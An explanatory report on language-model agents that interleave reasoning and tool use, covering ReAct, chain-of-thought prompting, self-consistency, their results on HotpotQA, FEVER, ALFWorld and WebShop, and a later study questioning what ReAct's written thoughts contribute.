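# Language-model agents that interleave reasoning and acting: ReAct, Tree of Thoughts and code actions

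## Agents, chains of thought and three design choices

A language-model agent is a system in which a large language model chooses actions, a program carries them out, and the results go back to the model as text for its next choice. Such agents browse the web, control robots and write software. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) dates the first coding agents, which read files and run commands on a computer, to around 2023 and their widespread use to early 2025. The basic agent design is slightly older than the first coding agents, and it has changed less than the models used in it.

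### From model to agent

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a web page, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless someone feeds the earlier text back in. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) says that to count as an agent, a model needs at least memory that carries over between calls and tools that act on an environment.

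*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) presents a method in which a language model writes out reasoning between its actions. In one reported run, the model has to judge the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. A program gives it the claim and a few solved examples, in which `search[...]` looks up a Wikipedia article and `finish[...]` delivers a verdict. The model writes the text `search[Reign Over Me]`. The program recognizes the format, fetches the opening of the article and appends it to the text, then gives the full text back to the model. The model writes that the article dates the film to 2007, followed by `finish[REFUTES]`, and the program stops.

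The cycle is the *agent loop*. The two commands are *actions*, the article text is an *observation*, and the full record of a run is its *trajectory*. The program around the model, which builds the prompts, executes the actions and decides when to stop, is the *scaffold*. Much of the 2026 literature calls it the "harness", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes the arrangement as agentic LLM = LLM + harness. This report uses "scaffold" for the whole program. Some writers reserve that word for what the program assembles before a run and use "harness" for what executes it, but *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* points out that real systems keep reassembling the scaffold during the run, so the two can't be cleanly separated.

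According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the scaffold determines what input the model receives, what it can do, how the state of the work persists and how errors are detected. Two agents built on the same model can therefore behave quite differently, and a test score measures the model and scaffold together. The scaffold also has to limit how long the agent runs. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes the loop as running until the task is complete or an execution bound stops it. If no bound covers the loop, it can keep calling the model and the tools indefinitely.

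Current products still use this cycle of reasoning, tool call and observation. *SkVM* (2026) finds it in Claude Code, OpenCode and OpenClaw, three widely used scaffolds. The actions now include reading a file, running a command and sending a request to another service, but the loop is the same whether the agent is checking a claim about a film or working on a software bug.

### Policy and context

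Yao and colleagues describe the loop in notation borrowed from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents acting for reward. At step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$ and takes an action $a_t$. Everything it has to go on is the *context*:

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$$

The *policy*, written $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, is the probability that the agent takes action $a_t$ when its context is $c_t$. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, and the scaffold either samples a continuation or takes the most likely one. In the film example, if we leave out the sentences of reasoning, $o_1$ is the claim, $a_1$ is the search, $o_2$ is the opening of the article and $a_2$ is the verdict. The model picks the verdict from the context $c_2 = (o_1, a_1, o_2)$.

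The context has to include earlier steps because a single observation rarely describes the full situation. An agent looking for a knife in a kitchen sees the drawer in front of it, but only the earlier entries in $c_t$ show which cupboards it has already tried. The model's weights don't change during an ordinary run, so the agent can use what it has found out only if that information is in the context.

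The formula is best taken as the ideal case, because real systems often don't give the model the full history. In WebGPT, an early browsing agent, the model started each step with a fresh context, and its only memory of previous steps was a written summary of the current state. Today's scaffolds also control how much of the history the model reads.

### Four test environments

The environment determines what counts as an observation or an action. Four environments recur in the research on these agents: two are built on Wikipedia, and two simulate a place where the agent has to complete a task.

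*HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018) contains about 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. One asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of "Apple". The article on Mother Love Bone identifies him as Andrew Wood, and an article on a different album connects Wood with the answer, Malfunkshun.

*FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) contains 185,445 claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia sentences, many of them deliberately altered. A system must label each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The three labels are equally common in the test set, so random guessing gets about 33% right.

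*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) presents a text version of a simulated household, where an agent types commands such as "go to" and "take" to complete six types of chore, for instance cleaning a knife and putting it on a countertop. The harder of its two test sets has 134 games, all in rooms that do not appear in the training games.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. An agent must satisfy each instruction by searching, choosing options and buying one item. The score gives partial credit for each requirement met, while the success rate counts only purchases that meet all of them. Human experts had a success rate of 59.6%.

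### Reasoning without acting

The policy can be hard to compute because choosing the right next action from a long context may take several steps of inference. A model that must output the action immediately has nowhere to write those steps down.

A *chain of thought* is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, without taking in outside information. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write such chains by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt. In one question, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the examples in the prompt gave only answers, but when they also showed the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the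 scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models of the day.

The steps in a chain of thought seem to improve accuracy only if they have content and come before the answer. Wei and colleagues tested whether the gain came simply from the extra computation a model gets by writing more text. They had models write a row of dots, as long as the equation the problem called for, before answering. Accuracy was about the same as with direct answers, both in this test and when the reasoning came after the answer.

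These results are for models from 2022, when the benefit appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them. *Reasoning models*, which came later, do not depend on worked examples in the prompt. Their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to produce long reasoning without being prompted to.

A single chain can still go wrong at any step. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed sampling many chains for the same question and returning the most common final answer. If $m$ chains end in answers $a_1, \ldots, a_m$ (here the subscripts number the chains, not time steps), the method returns

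$$\arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if a chain ended in $a$ and 0 otherwise. With 40 chains per question, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4% for PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters.

The method relies on correct chains agreeing with one another more than mistaken ones do, so the right answer can win without a majority. If 14 of the 40 chains reach it and the other 26 scatter over wrong answers with at most five votes each, the right answer wins. Counting votes requires checking whether two answers are the same, so the method suits numbers and multiple-choice letters far better than essays.

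Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability that the model gave to the chain, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than counting the votes equally. The model gave good and bad chains similar probabilities, which is a reason for some caution about methods that ask a model to grade its own work. Asking for a verdict is not quite the same as measuring a probability, however.

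Voting does little to correct a mistake that most of the chains share, and missing knowledge produces this kind of mistake. Given the film claim and no search tool, PaLM-540B reasoned that the film was American and was made in 2010, and concluded that the claim was "supported". The logic is valid, but the date is made up, and every later step depends on it.

Yao and colleagues measured how often this happens by reading 50 HotpotQA chains that ended in an answer marked wrong. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of them and faulty reasoning for 16%. In the remaining 28%, the answer was right but did not match the reference wording, so inventions made up nearly four in five of the genuine errors. Of 50 chains that ended in a correct answer, 14% also relied on something made up. The samples are small and the model is old, so the exact shares should not carry much weight today. Whatever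 the shares, a chain of thought has no step that checks its claims against outside information. Self-consistency with 21 chains raised the HotpotQA score only from 29.4% to 33.4%, a much smaller gain than on the arithmetic problems. This would be expected if the main limit is facts rather than slips in reasoning, though the two tests differ in other ways too.

### Acting without written reasoning

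The opposite arrangement gives the model tools but no room to write out its reasoning. Yao and colleagues built such an agent for comparison by deleting the reasoning from their example trajectories, leaving only actions and observations. On the film claim, it made the same `search` as before and retrieved the article with the 2007 date, but it still finished with "supported", so a model can evidently have a fact in its context without using it.

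In a longer failed run, in ALFWorld, the agent had to put a clean knife on a countertop. It picked up a knife, walked to another countertop, and tried to clean the knife with the sink from there. The environment returned "Nothing happens" because the agent was not at the sink. The agent then kept moving between countertops and repeating the same few commands until the record ends.

These examples were picked to illustrate a point and do not show how common such failures are. Shridhar and colleagues had already observed the second kind of failure with their own agent. They found that the reply to a failed command contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always takes its most likely action tends to repeat the mistake. They therefore had their agent generate alternative commands after a failure. The acting-only agent with the knife always took the most likely continuation, so its failure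 may be partly due to that setting rather than to the absence of reasoning.

Several earlier systems had put a language model in a loop with an environment, mostly without free-form written reasoning. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 on human demonstrations to answer questions by issuing browser commands, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022) introduced SayCan, a robot system that multiplied a language model's estimate that a skill would be useful by a learned estimate that it would succeed in the present situation. The robot executed the skill with the highest product and repeated the process until the model chose "done". In *Inner Monologue*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) objected that such planning assumes that each step succeeds, so they fed success reports,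 scene descriptions and human replies back into the prompt as text.

Yao and colleagues consider Inner Monologue the work closest to ReAct. But they argue that its "monologue" mostly restates what the environment looks like and what remains to be done, leaving little room for planning or for commonsense guesses, such as that a desk lamp is probably on a desk.

### Three choices

Anyone who builds an agent has to decide when the model reasons in writing. Acting-only agents never write out their reasoning, chain-of-thought prompting has the model reason only before its final answer, and ReAct has it reason between actions. This choice determines what enters the context besides commands and their results.

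Another design choice is how many paths to explore. The plain loop draws one action from $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$ at each step and continues from the result. Self-consistency runs many chains to the end and compares only their answers, whereas Tree of Thoughts, a search method, generates several continuations at intermediate steps and scores them to decide which to extend.

The last choice is the form of an action $a_t$. An action can be a structured object in the JSON data format that specifies one tool and its arguments, which is called *JSON tool calling*. It can also be program code that calls several tools and processes what they return, as in CodeAct.

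None of these choices determines another, so builders can combine them. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes LATS, for example, as joining the ReAct loop to tree search. The actions on each branch of such a tree could also be programs. The benefits of these choices may not be independent, though, because how much a search over several paths adds may well depend on how well the model already reasons along one path.

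## The ReAct loop: thought, action, observation

An acting-only agent has to choose each command in a single prediction, without first working through the problem in writing. Yao and colleagues let the model reason in free text between commands. They formally treated this text as another kind of action, so the agent loop needs almost no change.

### Language as an action

Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of actions that the environment can execute, such as `search[...]` on Wikipedia or "go to" in a simulated kitchen. ReAct adds a second set, $\mathcal{L}$, which contains every piece of text the model could write. The agent now chooses from both sets together:

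$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L}$$

An element $\hat{a}_t$ of $\mathcal{L}$ is a *thought*. It does not affect the environment, so no observation comes back, and the only thing that changes is the context:

$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

After an ordinary action the context becomes $(c_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, which contains something new from outside. A thought adds nothing that the model could not, in principle, have inferred from $c_t$ and its own training. But it does change the probabilities of the next action. If the agent writes exactly one thought before it acts, its overall probability of taking action $a$ is

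$$\sum_{\hat{a} \in \mathcal{L}} \pi(\hat{a} \mid c_t)\, \pi(a \mid c_t, \hat{a})$$

which need not equal $\pi(a \mid c_t)$, the probability for the same model with no thought. In the film example, once the model has written that the film dates from 2007 and so not from 2010, "refutes" is the obvious way to continue. A mistaken thought shifts the probabilities in the same way, and it stays in the context for later steps.

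The set $\mathcal{L}$ is unlimited, so an agent starting from scratch would be unlikely to find useful thoughts by trial and error. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM-540B, a model that already wrote fluent text. They kept its weights frozen and put a few complete trajectories in the prompt, in which a person had solved similar tasks and written out their reasoning. Some of these thoughts break the task into parts or extract the relevant fact from a long observation. Others supply common sense, track what the agent has finished, or change the plan after a failed search.

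*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) still uses this notation to explain ReAct, with the same policy and context update.

### The loop as a program

The code that Yao (2023), in *ReAct Prompting*, released runs the method on GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time. Simplified, its loop for HotpotQA is:

```
context = instructions + six examples + question
for i = 1 to 7:
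    text = model(context + "Thought i:", stop before "Observation i:")
    thought, action = split text at "Action i:"
    observation, done = environment(action)
    append thought, action and observation to context
    if done: return the answer
submit an empty answer
```

The stop condition in the third line prevents the model from inventing search results. A language model continues the pattern in its prompt, and in this prompt an observation follows every action. Without the stop, the model would write its own observation and reason from it. The scaffold instead ends generation after each action and inserts the real result.

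The loop ends when the model issues `finish[...]`, which makes the environment report that the task is done. If the model hasn't finished after seven steps, the program submits an empty answer, which counts as wrong. Yao and colleagues set the limit at seven steps for HotpotQA and five for FEVER because more steps did not improve the results. If the code can't find an action in the model's output, it keeps the first line as the thought and calls the model again for the action alone.

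In this version, the model writes a thought before every action, a pattern Yao and colleagues call *dense* thoughts. This suits question answering, where a run takes a few steps and most of the difficulty is in the reasoning. An ALFWorld chore can take more than 50 steps, many of them as simple as opening the next cupboard. The examples for these chores contain *sparse* thoughts, such as at the start of the task or when the agent finds the object, and the model decides when to write one.

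The ALFWorld code implements sparse thoughts by having the model write one line at a time. A line that starts with `think:` is a thought, and any other line is a command. The program answers every thought with "OK.", which is a reasonable stand-in for the missing observation in the formalism because it carries no information. Thoughts count toward the limit of 49 lines per run.

### A question answered in five steps

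For the two Wikipedia tasks, the agent has three commands. `search[...]` returns the first five sentences of the article with that title, or five similar titles if no such article exists. `lookup[...]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains a given string, like the find function in a browser. `finish[...]` submits the answer. Yao and colleagues knew these tools were much weaker than the retrieval systems of the day, but they wanted the model to find information as a person would, by reasoning about what to look up.

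One of the six HotpotQA examples is a question about the Colorado orogeny, an episode of mountain building. The answer is the elevation range of the area that the orogeny's eastern sector extends into.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the orogeny, then the area, then the area's elevation | `search[Colorado orogeny]` | It was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado |
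| 2 | The text does not mention the eastern sector | `lookup[eastern sector]` | The sector extends into the High Plains |
| 3 | The elevation of the High Plains is needed | `search[High Plains]` | The name refers to two distinct regions |
| 4 | The one in the United States is needed | `search[High Plains (United States)]` | The land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 ft |
| 5 | This is the range the question asks for | `finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft]` | |

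The first thought sets out a plan, and the second and fourth adjust the search when it did not return what the plan needed. Each later query also depends on an earlier result. The question doesn't mention the High Plains, so a model using only chain of thought would have to recall the link to them from memory.

Yao and colleagues made all their comparison prompts, including the acting-only one, by removing parts of the ReAct examples, so every method uses the same examples in a different format. Removing the actions and observations gives a chain-of-thought prompt. Removing the thoughts as well leaves only questions and answers, which they call standard prompting.

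### Results on questions and claims

All of the following results date from 2022, and the models behind them are long superseded. The scores for PaLM-540B were:

| Method | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | FEVER (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency, 21 chains | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
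| ReAct, falling back on self-consistency | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Self-consistency, falling back on ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |

ReAct beat acting alone by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. It also beat chain of thought by 4.6 points on FEVER, where Yao and colleagues point out that a true claim and a false one may differ only in a small detail, so looking it up helps. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored two points below chain of thought and slightly below standard prompting. Access to Wikipedia therefore did not help PaLM there, even though people had written the questions from Wikipedia.

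However, I would not read much into gaps of one or two points. *ReAct Prompting* lists PaLM's scores as 29.4 on HotpotQA and 62.2 on FEVER, while the paper reports 27.4 and 60.9. *ReAct Prompting* describes its scores as results on 500 random questions per task. With 500 questions and a score near 30%, the standard error is about two percentage points, which is as large as the HotpotQA gap between ReAct and chain of thought.

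The combined methods did best. One starts with ReAct and switches to self-consistency if the agent has not answered within the step limit. The other starts with self-consistency and switches to ReAct if the most common answer gets fewer than half the votes. This second rule treats disagreement among the chains as a sign that the model lacks the facts. That is sensible, but it fails when most chains give the same wrong answer, because the agent then never searches.

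The best HotpotQA score, 35.1%, is 7.7 points above plain ReAct but only 1.7 above self-consistency, which uses no tools. On FEVER, the better combination beat each of its parts by about four points, so tools and memory seemed to complement each other there. The combinations also needed only three to five chains to match the score self-consistency reached with 21.

All of these methods scored well below specialized systems. Yao and colleagues report that the best supervised systems of the time reached 67.5% on HotpotQA and 89.5% on FEVER, after training on roughly 140,000 and 90,000 examples respectively.

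### Fewer inventions, more reasoning errors

The similar HotpotQA scores hide quite different mistakes. Yao and colleagues labelled 100 ReAct trajectories by hand in the same way as the 100 chains of thought, half of them with correct answers and half with incorrect ones. Invented facts or reasoning, which accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures, accounted for none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors went the other way, making up 47% of ReAct's failures against 16% for chain of thought. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. In 29% the answer was right but had the wrong wording, about the same share as for chain of thought. (Odd percentages can't come from exactly 50 cases, so the number of ReAct failures behind these figures must have been slightly different.)

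These are shares of the failures, not of all questions. ReAct failed on 72.6% of HotpotQA questions and chain of thought on 70.6%, so reasoning errors led to wrong answers on roughly 34% of all questions for ReAct and 11% for chain of thought. Made-up content led to wrong answers on about 40% of all questions for chain of thought. The labels also allow a rough correction of the scores. We can count answers with the wrong wording as correct, and count correct answers that relied on made-up content as wrong. The latter were 6% of ReAct's successes and 14% of chain of thought's. With these changes, ReAct scores about 47% and chain of thought about 45%. Samples of 50 are far too small to show which method is better, but they do suggest that ReAct was not really worse than chain of thought on HotpotQA.

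In one kind of reasoning error specific to ReAct, the model got stuck repeating the same thought and action. Yao and colleagues suspected that the cause was *greedy decoding*, in which the model always writes the most likely next word. This is plausible, because each repetition strengthens the pattern in the context, but they did not test it. Newer agents can also get stuck, possibly for different reasons.

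Other errors look more like poor planning. One question names nine members of the cast of *Hairspray* and asks for the middle name of the actress who appeared with them. The agent began searching for the cast members one at a time, in the order the question listed them, although it could not have reached the end of the list in its seven steps. The obvious move was to search for the show itself.

A failed search can also keep the model from using information it could otherwise recall. Given the FEVER claim that Soyuz was part of the American space program, ReAct found an article about the word "Soyuz" and then one about American space policy. Neither settled the matter, so it answered that there was not enough information, when the correct label was "refuted". PaLM could recall the relevant fact, because its chain of thought for the same claim stated that Soyuz is a Russian spacecraft. But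 that chain then mentioned cooperation between NASA and Russia and wrongly concluded that the claim was supported.

An agent with a search tool can still make things up when the tool returns nothing, even if its final answer is right. Asked whether the board game San Marco or About Time came out first, ReAct retrieved an article about a district of Venice and found nothing on the other game. It then wrote that About Time was a film from 2013 and correctly picked San Marco. The 0% figure for inventions therefore covers only the failures that Yao and colleagues sampled.

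### Household chores

The paper's best-known claim is that ReAct beat earlier methods on ALFWorld by 34 percentage points. The earlier method is BUTLER, an agent that Shridhar and colleagues trained to imitate expert demonstrations. ReAct saw only two examples per task. For each of the six types of chore, Yao and colleagues wrote three example trajectories, and by choosing two and varying their order they obtained six different prompts. Success rates on the 134 test games were:

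| Agent | Best run (%) | Average over six prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 71 | 57 |
| ReAct with Inner-Monologue-style thoughts | 53 | 48 |
| Acting only | 45 | not reported |
| BUTLER | 37 | not reported |

The 34-point gap is between ReAct's best of six runs (71%) and BUTLER's best of eight (37%). ReAct's average across its six prompts was 57%, which is 20 points above BUTLER's best run.

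ReAct also had a separate prompt for each of the six chores, whereas BUTLER's 37% comes from one policy trained on all of them. Shridhar and colleagues also trained specialist policies for single chores, whose success rates on unseen games ranged from 22% to 100% and averaged about 51%. ReAct's lead over that average is around 20 points for its best run and around six for its average run. This is still impressive for an agent given two examples instead of a large set of demonstrations.

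There was also a stronger trained agent than BUTLER. *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers* (2021) reports that GPT-2, a far smaller language model than PaLM, completed 95% of the unseen games after *fine-tuning* (further training on new examples) with a fourteenth as many demonstrations as BUTLER. Yao and colleagues do not include this agent in their comparison, where BUTLER is the only earlier ALFWorld agent.

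The comparison with the acting-only agent is better evidence of what thoughts contribute, because both agents used the same model and the same trajectories. ReAct did better with all six prompts, with relative gains of 33% to 90% and an average of 62%. That average implies that the acting-only agent succeeded in about 35% of games on a typical prompt. ReAct's worst run succeeded in 48% of games, more than the best acting-only run.

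The size of the benefit depends heavily on the prompts. The paper's breakdown by chore seems to use the best of the six prompts for each chore separately, since its acting-only figures average 64%, while the best complete acting-only run scored 45%. ReAct's figures in the breakdown average 75%, so if the prompt were tuned for each chore, thoughts would add about 11 points instead of 26. One acting-only example in the appendix also contains a thought, so that baseline may have included some written reasoning. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's success on such tasks to the similarity between the prompt examples and the test problem.

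Yao and colleagues also tested whether the content of the thoughts matters. They rewrote the same trajectories in the style of Inner Monologue, with frequent thoughts that only broke down the current goal or restated the current subgoal. These thoughts left out when a subgoal was complete, what came next and where an object was likely to be. The best run scored 53%, 18 points below ReAct's best, and the average was nine points lower. Full thoughts did better on five of the six chores, but on cleaning they scored 58% against 68% for the restricted style.

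In one failed run with the restricted thoughts, the agent was told to put a clean knife on a countertop and kept writing that it needed to find a clean knife. It picked up a knife, put it on the countertop without washing it, and then kept trying to put it there again until the end of the record. Yao and colleagues suggest that the wording of the thought led the model to treat the knife as already clean. In the same game, ReAct picked up the knife, wrote that it next needed to clean it at the sink, and completed the task.

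The experiment compares two ways of writing thoughts that differ in both content and frequency, so the nine-point gap could come partly from the clutter of repeated lines in the context. It does not compare ReAct with the original Inner Monologue system, which controlled robots and received its feedback from outside the model.

### Shopping

On WebShop, with one example in the prompt, ReAct bought a fully matching product for 40.0% of 500 instructions, compared with 30.1% for an agent that only acted. The gap is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The acting-only agent was about level with the trained agents, which reached 29.1% after imitating 1,012 human shopping sessions and 28.7% with reinforcement learning added. Adding thoughts raised the average score, which includes partial credit, only from 62.3 to 66.6, so they seem to have mostly helped the agent get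 the last requirement or two right. Human experts were well ahead at 59.6%, and they looked at more products and reworded their searches more often.

One instruction was to buy a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The acting-only agent clicked on the first result, a strawberry banana product, and bought it for $85. The ReAct agent wrote a sentence comparing the top three results, opened the third and selected the right options. Its thought before the purchase mentioned a pack of six, but it selected the pack of sixteen, as the instruction required, so the model evidently does not always do what it has written.

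The results roughly carried over to GPT-3. *ReAct Prompting* reports that GPT-3 had success rates of 78.4% on ALFWorld, above PaLM's best, and 35.8% on WebShop, below PaLM's best. On FEVER, it scored about eight points lower than PaLM. These runs did not include an acting-only agent for comparison, so they show that the loop works with a different model but not how much the thoughts contributed.

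### Editing thoughts and training on them

A person can steer a ReAct agent by editing its thoughts, because later actions depend on the thoughts in the context. In an ALFWorld example from Yao and colleagues, the agent failed because one thought contained a false statement. After a person deleted that sentence and added hints to a later thought, the agent completed the task. An acting-only agent is harder to correct because a person would have to change many individual commands, and changing a few might not affect the rest. Yao and colleagues reported a single demonstration and left a systematic study to future work.

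They also fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM, with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters, to generate a whole ReAct trajectory from a question. Writing thousands of training trajectories by hand would have taken a lot of work, so they had PaLM-540B generate them with the ReAct prompt and kept 3,000 that ended in a correct answer. For comparison, they did the same with trajectories from the other three methods.

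With prompting alone, ReAct was the worst of the four methods on HotpotQA for both the 8-billion and 62-billion-parameter models. Small models apparently could not learn both reasoning and tool use from a few examples. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four. The fine-tuned 8-billion model outscored every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the fine-tuned 62-billion model outscored every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

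Fine-tuning on standard answers or chains of thought worked much less well. Yao and colleagues' explanation is that the model then memorizes facts, some of them false, that are of little use for the next question. Training on trajectories that include searches instead teaches it a procedure for finding facts, which it can use on new questions. Acting-only trajectories also beat both formats without tools, which fits this explanation.

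Selecting trajectories by their final answer is crude. It keeps runs that were right by luck, like the one about the board games, and discards failures the model might learn from. But it gets around a technical obstacle that *ReST Meets ReAct* (Aksitov, Miryoosefi and colleagues, 2023) describes. A search engine is not differentiable, so developers cannot train the agent and its tools end to end as they would a neural network. Saved trajectories avoid this problem because they record the search results as text.

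Aksitov and colleagues used the ReAct format for an agent that improves itself. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) also starts by fine-tuning an agent on ReAct trajectories for ALFWorld and WebShop, then trains it in rounds on data it has collected itself, including failed runs. Developers of later reasoning models went further and trained the reasoning itself.

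## What the written thoughts contribute

ReAct agents beat acting-only agents on ALFWorld and WebShop in the original experiments, but the comparison does not show which part of the method was responsible. A prompt with thoughts makes the model plan before it acts and comment between actions. It also contains a written explanation of how to solve a very similar task, since the ALFWorld examples always show the same type of chore as the test game. An agent might gain from copying that explanation without reasoning much itself.

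In *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025) tested what the written thoughts contribute to ReAct by rewriting the worked examples and keeping the rest of the setup the same. They conclude that the position and content of the thoughts matter little, and that ReAct works because its examples resemble the test problem. The study first appeared in 2024 as *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*.

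### Rewriting the worked examples

The models closely imitate the two solved games in each ALFWorld prompt. If those examples contain no thoughts, the agent writes none during the test.

To test whether the position of the thoughts matters, Bhambri and colleagues combined all the thoughts in an example into one long thought before the first command. An agent can't know in advance which cabinet holds the spray bottle, so they wrote each discovery as an if-then statement, such as if the agent finds a spray bottle, then it needs to take it. To test whether the content matters, they replaced the thoughts with a placebo, a stock instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step. In another test, they kept the original kind of thoughts but took both examples from a different chore.

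| Model | Games | Acting only (%) | ReAct (%) | Thoughts moved to start (%) | Placebo thoughts (%) | Examples from another chore (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 134 | 34.3 | 27.6 | 46.6 | 30.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Instruct | 134 | 44.0 | 50.7 | 61.9 | 41.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4, older release | 60 | not reported | 23.3 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4, newer release | 60 | 70.0 | 26.7 | 40.0 | 36.6 | 3.3 |
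| Claude 3 Opus | 60 | 43.3 | 56.6 | 50.0 | 30.0 | 6.6 |

Moving the thoughts to the start raised every OpenAI model's score by 11 to 20 points and lowered Claude's by about 7. When both examples came from a different chore, every model's success rate was between 0 and 6.6%.

The other chore was sometimes similar to the assigned one. For instance, an agent that had to clean an object was given two examples of cooling one. In a related test, GPT-3.5-Instruct's success rate fell from 52% to 9% when it had to put two objects in a place but its examples involved only one object. With one example of the right chore and one of another, Claude scored 60% and GPT-3.5-Turbo 28.3%, no worse than with two matching examples, but GPT-3.5-Instruct dropped to 17.9%.

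The wording of the examples also mattered. When Bhambri and colleagues replaced 36 names of objects and places in them with synonyms, such as "cupboard" for "cabinet", GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%. Claude's fell by only about seven percentage points. The researchers infer that the models mostly retrieve and adapt the solution in the prompt instead of reasoning about the household.

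### How far the argument goes

The agent still writes a plan when its thoughts are moved to the start, so the result is evidence against interleaving but not against thoughts in general. ALFWorld also suits early planning because the steps for each chore are nearly always the same and the main unknown is where the object is. Bhambri and colleagues themselves note that moving the thoughts is possible only because the household does not change on its own. In the question about the Colorado orogeny, by contrast, the agent could not have planned its search for the High Plains at the start.

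The placebo, in which the thoughts had nothing to do with the task, is a better test of whether their content matters, and its results do not fit the conclusion well. With the placebo, Claude's score fell from 56.6% to 30%, and GPT-3.5-Instruct's fell from 50.7% to 41%. (The 2024 version showed a smaller drop for GPT-3.5-Instruct because it gave the model's ReAct score as 44.7%.) These are the two models that did better with ReAct than by acting alone. GPT-3.5-Turbo and the newer GPT-4 did worse with ReAct than by acting alone, and slightly better with the placebo than with ReAct.

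For all four models with an acting-only score, emptying the thoughts moved the result toward that score, and in two cases past it. We would expect this if the content of the thoughts influences the agent, helping some models and harming others. The evidence is limited, because it comes from only four models and some of the differences are tiny.

The samples are small for the stronger models. With 60 games and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the standard error of a difference between two such scores is about nine. Claude's drop under the placebo is roughly three times the standard error for that comparison, so it is probably real. GPT-4's gain from 23.3% to 43.3% is a little over twice its standard error. Claude's loss from moving the thoughts to the start could easily be chance. (GPT-3.5-Turbo's 46.6% does not correspond to a whole number of wins in 134 games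 but does match 28 in 60. It may come from the smaller sample, or it may average the rates for the six chores.)

The oddest result is that the newer GPT-4 scored 70% without any thoughts but 26.7% with ReAct, a gap of about five standard errors. It scored 36.6% with placebo thoughts, so much of the harm seems to come from having thoughts in the transcript, whatever they contain.

Other results also suggest a problem with the format. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B scored zero on ALFWorld in every condition, and Claude 3 Haiku did not produce a correctly formed command in any game. GPT-3, an older model, had reached 78.4% in Yao's run of the same method. GPT-4o seems unlikely to be worse than GPT-3 at planning a task such as putting a soap bottle on a toilet. More likely, models trained for conversation had trouble continuing a game transcript line by line, as the original prompt requires. If so,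 the study partly measures how well a prompt from 2022 suits later chat models. Bhambri and colleagues instead take the low scores as evidence that ReAct's benefits do not carry over to newer models.

Their WebShop results have the same weakness, but more severely. Every model bought the right product less than 9% of the time in every condition, compared with 40% for PaLM in the original work. GPT-4 improved from 4% to 8% when the thoughts moved to the start, but that is only two more correct purchases out of 50. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that scores were low because their randomly drawn shopping instructions had less in common with the example in the prompt. We can't learn much about what the thoughts contribute from scores this close to zero.

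The dependence on matching examples is the most consistent finding, since it appears in all five models. But the examples also teach the agent which commands to use, because the ALFWorld prompt contains only one line of instructions besides them. For chores that involve putting an object somewhere, the mismatched examples came from a chore about examining an object, so the agent may never have seen the command for putting something down. In the synonym test, the simulator kept its original vocabulary, so it would have rejected commands from an agent that copied "cupboard" from the examples. Bhambri and colleagues accuse the models of this kind of copying, but an agent that used the wrong word may still have planned correctly.

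The study also provides little evidence about agents whose prompts contain no worked examples, which includes most current agents. These agents receive instructions and tool descriptions, and they learn to reason between calls during training. For prompts that still rely on examples, the result suggests covering every type of task the agent will face. When Bhambri and colleagues gave the models one example of each of the six chores, with the one matching the current task last, the scores stayed close to ReAct's.

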